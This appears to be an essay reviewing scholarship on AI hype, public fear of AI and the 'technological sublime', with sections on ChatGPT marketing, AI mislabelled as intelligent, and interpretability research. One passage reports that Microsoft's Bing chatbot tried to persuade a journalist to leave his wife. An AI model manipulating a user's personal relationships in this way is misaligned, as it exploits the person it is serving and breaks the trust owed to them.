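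Fear of AI also varies with politics and country. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals after 2023, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups have access to the same chatbots, so the technology's complexity cannot by itself explain why only liberals became more afraid. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), which covers a 32-country survey, found Americans more pessimistic than people in most other countries about AI's effects on jobs and online disinformation, so US polls are a poor guide to how frightened people are elsewhere.

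A poll cannot show whether any of this fear is unreasonable, because that depends on how dangerous AI is and how each person came to be afraid, and a poll measures neither. One respondent may have spent months reading safety research and another may have watched a film the night before, but both count towards the 38% who are very concerned. Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI fear it more, but this does not show that their fear is unreasonable, since those who know more could be complacent. To find out whether fear displaces reasoning, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons, give them good evidence for and against the danger, and see whether the most frightened were less likely to change their minds.

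## The idea applied to AI hype, and the objections

When Ames wrote the editorial in 2018, critics mostly argued about "algorithms". Bucher (2025), in *Beyond the hype*, writes that public and academic talk is now full of "AI", while "algorithm" has become somewhat less prominent. Much of the criticism has also shifted to AI, and it usually targets hype, meaning public claims, hopeful or fearful, that go beyond the evidence. Hype is a kind of claim, whereas the sublime is a feeling. An exaggerated advertisement for accounting software is hype but inspires no awe, and a person can feel awe at a machine that does everything its makers promised.

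### How ChatGPT became a spectacle

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) traces the hype about ChatGPT and its rivals from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis looked for recurring metaphors, motifs and stories in the websites of six chatbots (including archived versions), statements by 17 prominent figures such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and 86 New York Times articles. This interpretive method can show what people said, but not how common each theme was or what readers felt.

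Bareis finds four narratives. One, which Bareis calls "strategic ignorance", presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. In 2023 ChatGPT's opening page invited users to "Ask me anything", and Meta's chatbot had a similar page. At first ChatGPT could not look anything up, and produced its answers by predicting likely words from patterns in its training text. Three of the six companies, Google, IBM and Mistral, had more sober pages that avoided this exaggeration.

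In February 2023 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Elon Musk had already called ChatGPT "scary good". Bareis describes reactions that swung between panic and awe, the mixture that Nye and Ames call sublime.

Another narrative was the battle between technology giants. The newspaper wrote of an "arms race", and Bareis finds that it used such metaphors more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai said that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Bareis did not study any readers, but thinks the spectacle left its audience in "strangely passive awe", unable to control events or look away. This is close to Ames's claim that awe displaces reasoning.

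The last narrative pairs apocalypse with a quasi-religious calling. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, and in May a statement from the Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On the hopeful side, Altman wrote that a successful transition to superintelligence was perhaps "the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". Bareis argues that talk of catastrophe crowded out questions about who owns the models and data, and about the misinformation chatbots were already producing.

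Bareis's own evidence complicates this argument. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have required safety testing and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Large technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. If the warnings were only a distraction that suited the companies, the companies had little reason to fight the resulting bill. Bareis's objection that the bill dealt with speculative dangers instead of present ones is a disagreement about priorities.

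Bareis also describes the people who spread hype as indifferent to whether what they say is true, but published statements can't establish indifference. The list of 17 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who helped develop modern AI, and they may believe their own warnings.

Bourne (2024), in *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism*, pays more attention to the advertising and public relations trades, which Bourne says deliberately stir up excitement and fear. Companies such as Google and Meta can keep hype going because they own the platforms that carry so much advertising and news. Regulators mostly look for violations by a single firm or campaign, so they are poorly equipped to deal with the total effect of hype.

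### Public tests and a loose name

Unlike a newsroom's traffic dashboard, chatbots and image generators produce things that people associate with minds. Hong (2024), in *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, describes a series of public dramas over whether generative AI is "really" intelligent or creative. An AI-generated picture won an art prize at a local fair, and humanoid robots gave a press conference at a United Nations event. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, but a later evaluation found that the comparison appeared to rest on a skewed set of human scores.

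In Hong's view, these tests encourage people to take a convincing product as proof of a humanlike process behind it. Hong draws on the anthropologist Alfred Gell, who argued that people credit portraits, charms and carved canoes with the power to act because these objects affect them. The same thing happened in 2022, when an artist known as Supercomposite noticed that a creepy, doll-like face kept returning in AI-generated images and named it Loab. People then speculated about the software's memory and even its spirituality.

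Hong calls this misrecognition "strategic" because it benefits investors and chief executives. While the public argues about whether a machine can think, it spends less time on who profits from the machine and who is harmed by it. Hong also doubts that teaching people how the technology works would end the confusion, since ignorance is not its only cause, and this doubt counts against Ames's remedy.

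But Hong's evidence doesn't justify the word "strategic". In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that one of the company's chatbots must be sentient, and Google fired him. Hong notes that the firing drew even more attention to the claim, but a company that wanted people to believe its chatbot was sentient would be unlikely to fire the engineer who said so.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the name "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy coined it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project, and Bender considers it a marketing term from the start. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, match photographs of faces and write text. People readily imagine a mind behind fluent text, and Bender argues that the shared name lets salespeople use this effect to sell unrelated products. Bender adds that these are separate systems,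 each built for its own purpose. This is less true than it used to be, since a single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. Still, a police force considering face-matching software can't judge it by a chatbot's fluency.

One of Bender's examples is from Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders, with the stated aim of preventing corruption. Bender replies that if these decisions need judgement, the people elected to make them are shirking their duty. This resembles the last step of Ames's argument, in which the people responsible for a system are overlooked, though it could happen without anyone in Albania feeling awe.

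Bareis, Hong and Bender make arguments similar to those in Ames's editorial but do not cite it. Hong takes the technological sublime directly from Nye. Bareis cites Campolo and Crawford's *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), which cites the editorial and also draws on Ames's earlier work on charisma. This one indirect link is too little to show that Ames influenced Bareis.

### Harm without hype

Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, think critics put too much effort into exposing exaggeration. They agree that hype is everywhere and that people should rebut false claims. But to call a tool hype is to say that it can't do what its sellers promise, and Blix and Glimmer argue that most of the harm would remain even if all the false promises disappeared.

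Blix and Glimmer use wages as one example. When a company says that AI will soon replace office workers, the claim serves as an advertisement to investors and a threat to the workers. The threat can hold down pay even if the software does the job badly, because employers often accept lower quality at a lower price, as shoppers do with cheap furniture and clothes. Blix and Glimmer offer no wage data, but Bender describes a case consistent with their argument. After ChatGPT appeared, translators found their usual work dwindling and received offers to correct machine translations instead, which paid less but was not correspondingly easier.

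Another example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" initiative, which uses AI to scan social media and cancel visas. Blix and Glimmer argue that such a programme can achieve its purpose despite errors, since people will censor themselves if they think anyone could be next. They infer this purpose partly from two deportation cases in which officials declined to correct mistakes, but they do not say that AI made those mistakes.

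Their objection is serious for critics who only fact-check AI companies, but it is weaker against Ames, who shares their interest in who holds power. Their account of the visa programme even relies on the terror half of the sublime. They say the system frightens people because nobody can tell whom it will pick or why, and Burke said something similar about despots who keep out of sight.

Exposing exaggeration can also help workers, at least where the threat of being replaced depends on their believing that software could do their jobs. It does little for a translator whose clients know the machine is worse and use it anyway.

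### Awe that remembers people

Rini (2024) argues in *The Artificial Sublime* that generative AI can offer a sublime with real aesthetic value. If so, awe of it need not be a mistake. Kant thought works of art could not be properly sublime because we know a person made them, so they don't overwhelm our sense of what people can do. Rini replies that generative AI also has limits, but not human ones.

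Rini used the image generator DALL-E 3 to produce pictures of a space shuttle and a New York subway train wrecked in a sea of ice, in the style of the Romantic painter Caspar David Friedrich. Rini also asked Microsoft's chatbot to write a scene for George Eliot's *Middlemarch* in which a helicopter crashes in the town square and a grateful record producer makes one resident famous on TikTok. In the chatbot's scene, that resident was Mary Garth, a minor character. Rini thinks she was the right choice, though the prose was poor.

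Rini finds the sublime in the number of possible combinations, not in any one of these results. There are far more combinations than human artists could ever produce. Thinking about that number overwhelms us and makes us feel our limits, which is the first stage of Kant's mathematical sublime. We recover when we remember that people worked out the mathematics and supplied the words and pictures in the training data.

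So Rini's awe depends on remembering the same people whom awe hides in Ames's account. Rini and Ames describe different experiences, and both can occur. Rini's is modelled on Kant, while Ames's is closer to Burke. Anyone who reaches Rini's second stage has already done part of what Ames asks.

But that second stage is shakier than Kant's. Kant's spectator discovers a power of reason in themselves, whereas most chatbot users can only take pride in mathematics that somebody else worked out. Users contributed writing and pictures, which companies took from the internet. Bender describes this as an attempt to appropriate people's labour without paying for it. An illustrator who recognises their style in an AI image may feel robbed. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI felt more awe, so many people may never get beyond the first stage, though they did not test this.

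Rini also discusses Kant's dynamical sublime, which involves a threatening power. GPT-4 wrote speeches for the murderous judge in Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood Meridian*, recast as an American officer in Iraq. Rini thinks future systems could let readers confront a tempting form of evil and come away more committed to morality. But the reader would then be in awe of a fictional character, as with any good novel, and could forget about the machine.

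### Awe that tracks ability

People may also feel awe because the systems really are astonishing. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In the second game AlphaGo made a move that surprised the experts. Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost to an earlier version of the program, called it "not a human move" and said it was beautiful. Hong treats the match as a staged spectacle, but Fan Hui knows the game too well to be admiring the move out of ignorance.

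Some of the criticism of AI hype is also out of date, because it depends on the systems being weak and language models can now prove theorems. Bareis wrote that language models are not designed for logic, and Hong relied on researchers who describe generative AI as recombining text without meaning.

Campolo and Crawford have a better reply. They argue that talk of magic covers up failures but also matters when systems succeed, because people then treat accuracy as a reason to do without explanations, and the makers escape responsibility for the systems' effects. Mathematics is an unusual case because a computer can verify every step of a proof that a model writes in the proof-checking language Lean, so nobody needs to understand the model to trust the result. A judge has no such way to check a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date.

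We also cannot tell from a system's ability who controls it or where it fails. Campolo and Crawford discuss a study in which Wang and Kosinski used deep learning to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The researchers used only two categories for gender and two for orientation, and hired workers removed photographs of people who were not white. Even accurate predictions could not show how well the system would work for the people left out. The researchers, not the people in the photographs, had chosen the categories.

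A fluent model can also get facts wrong. In July 2024, as Bareis notes, Meta apologised for its chatbot's statement that the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump never happened. Bender draws on a 2022 survey in which Raji and colleagues traced documented AI failures to developers who set their system an impossible task or made engineering mistakes, and to sellers who overstated what a product could do. These failures come from people as much as from software, which is a good reason to look at the makers, as Ames proposes.

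None of this makes Fan Hui's admiration unreasonable. People can admire a brilliant Go player and still not take their word on history.

### Reading the neurons

The impenetrable black box, which Ames treats as a myth, has always been partly real for the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Campolo and Crawford quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called deep learning "still a kind of magic" because researchers had only begun to understand why it worked. Rini quotes Alan Turing, who predicted in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

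Bender is suspicious when developers call their models mysterious. If they can't say how a model produces its answers, Bender argues, they have no grounds for claiming that it "reasons", because it may do well on a test in some other way. A computer-checked proof shows what a model can produce, but not what happened inside the model.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to understand what happens inside neural networks. An artificial neuron is a small unit that combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. To get around this problem, researchers at Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, as described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). The autoencoder breaks the combined activity of many neurons into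 millions of simpler patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures. When the researchers strengthened it, the model described itself as the bridge.

This supports the view that algorithms are less opaque than the public is told, since researchers can say what many of the parts do. But knowing what the parts do doesn't explain a particular answer, and researchers still have to work out how huge numbers of features combine to produce one. The Anthropic researchers acknowledged that they had found only a small part of the concepts in the model. Users also can't learn from a list of features whether a particular answer is a guess.

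Studying the neurons also can't reveal why a company chose its training data or who will hear a complaint. Anyone with the skill and equipment can examine an open model, but the company decides who may look inside a closed one. Its own researchers could learn to read every neuron while the model remained a black box to someone whose loan application it had rejected.
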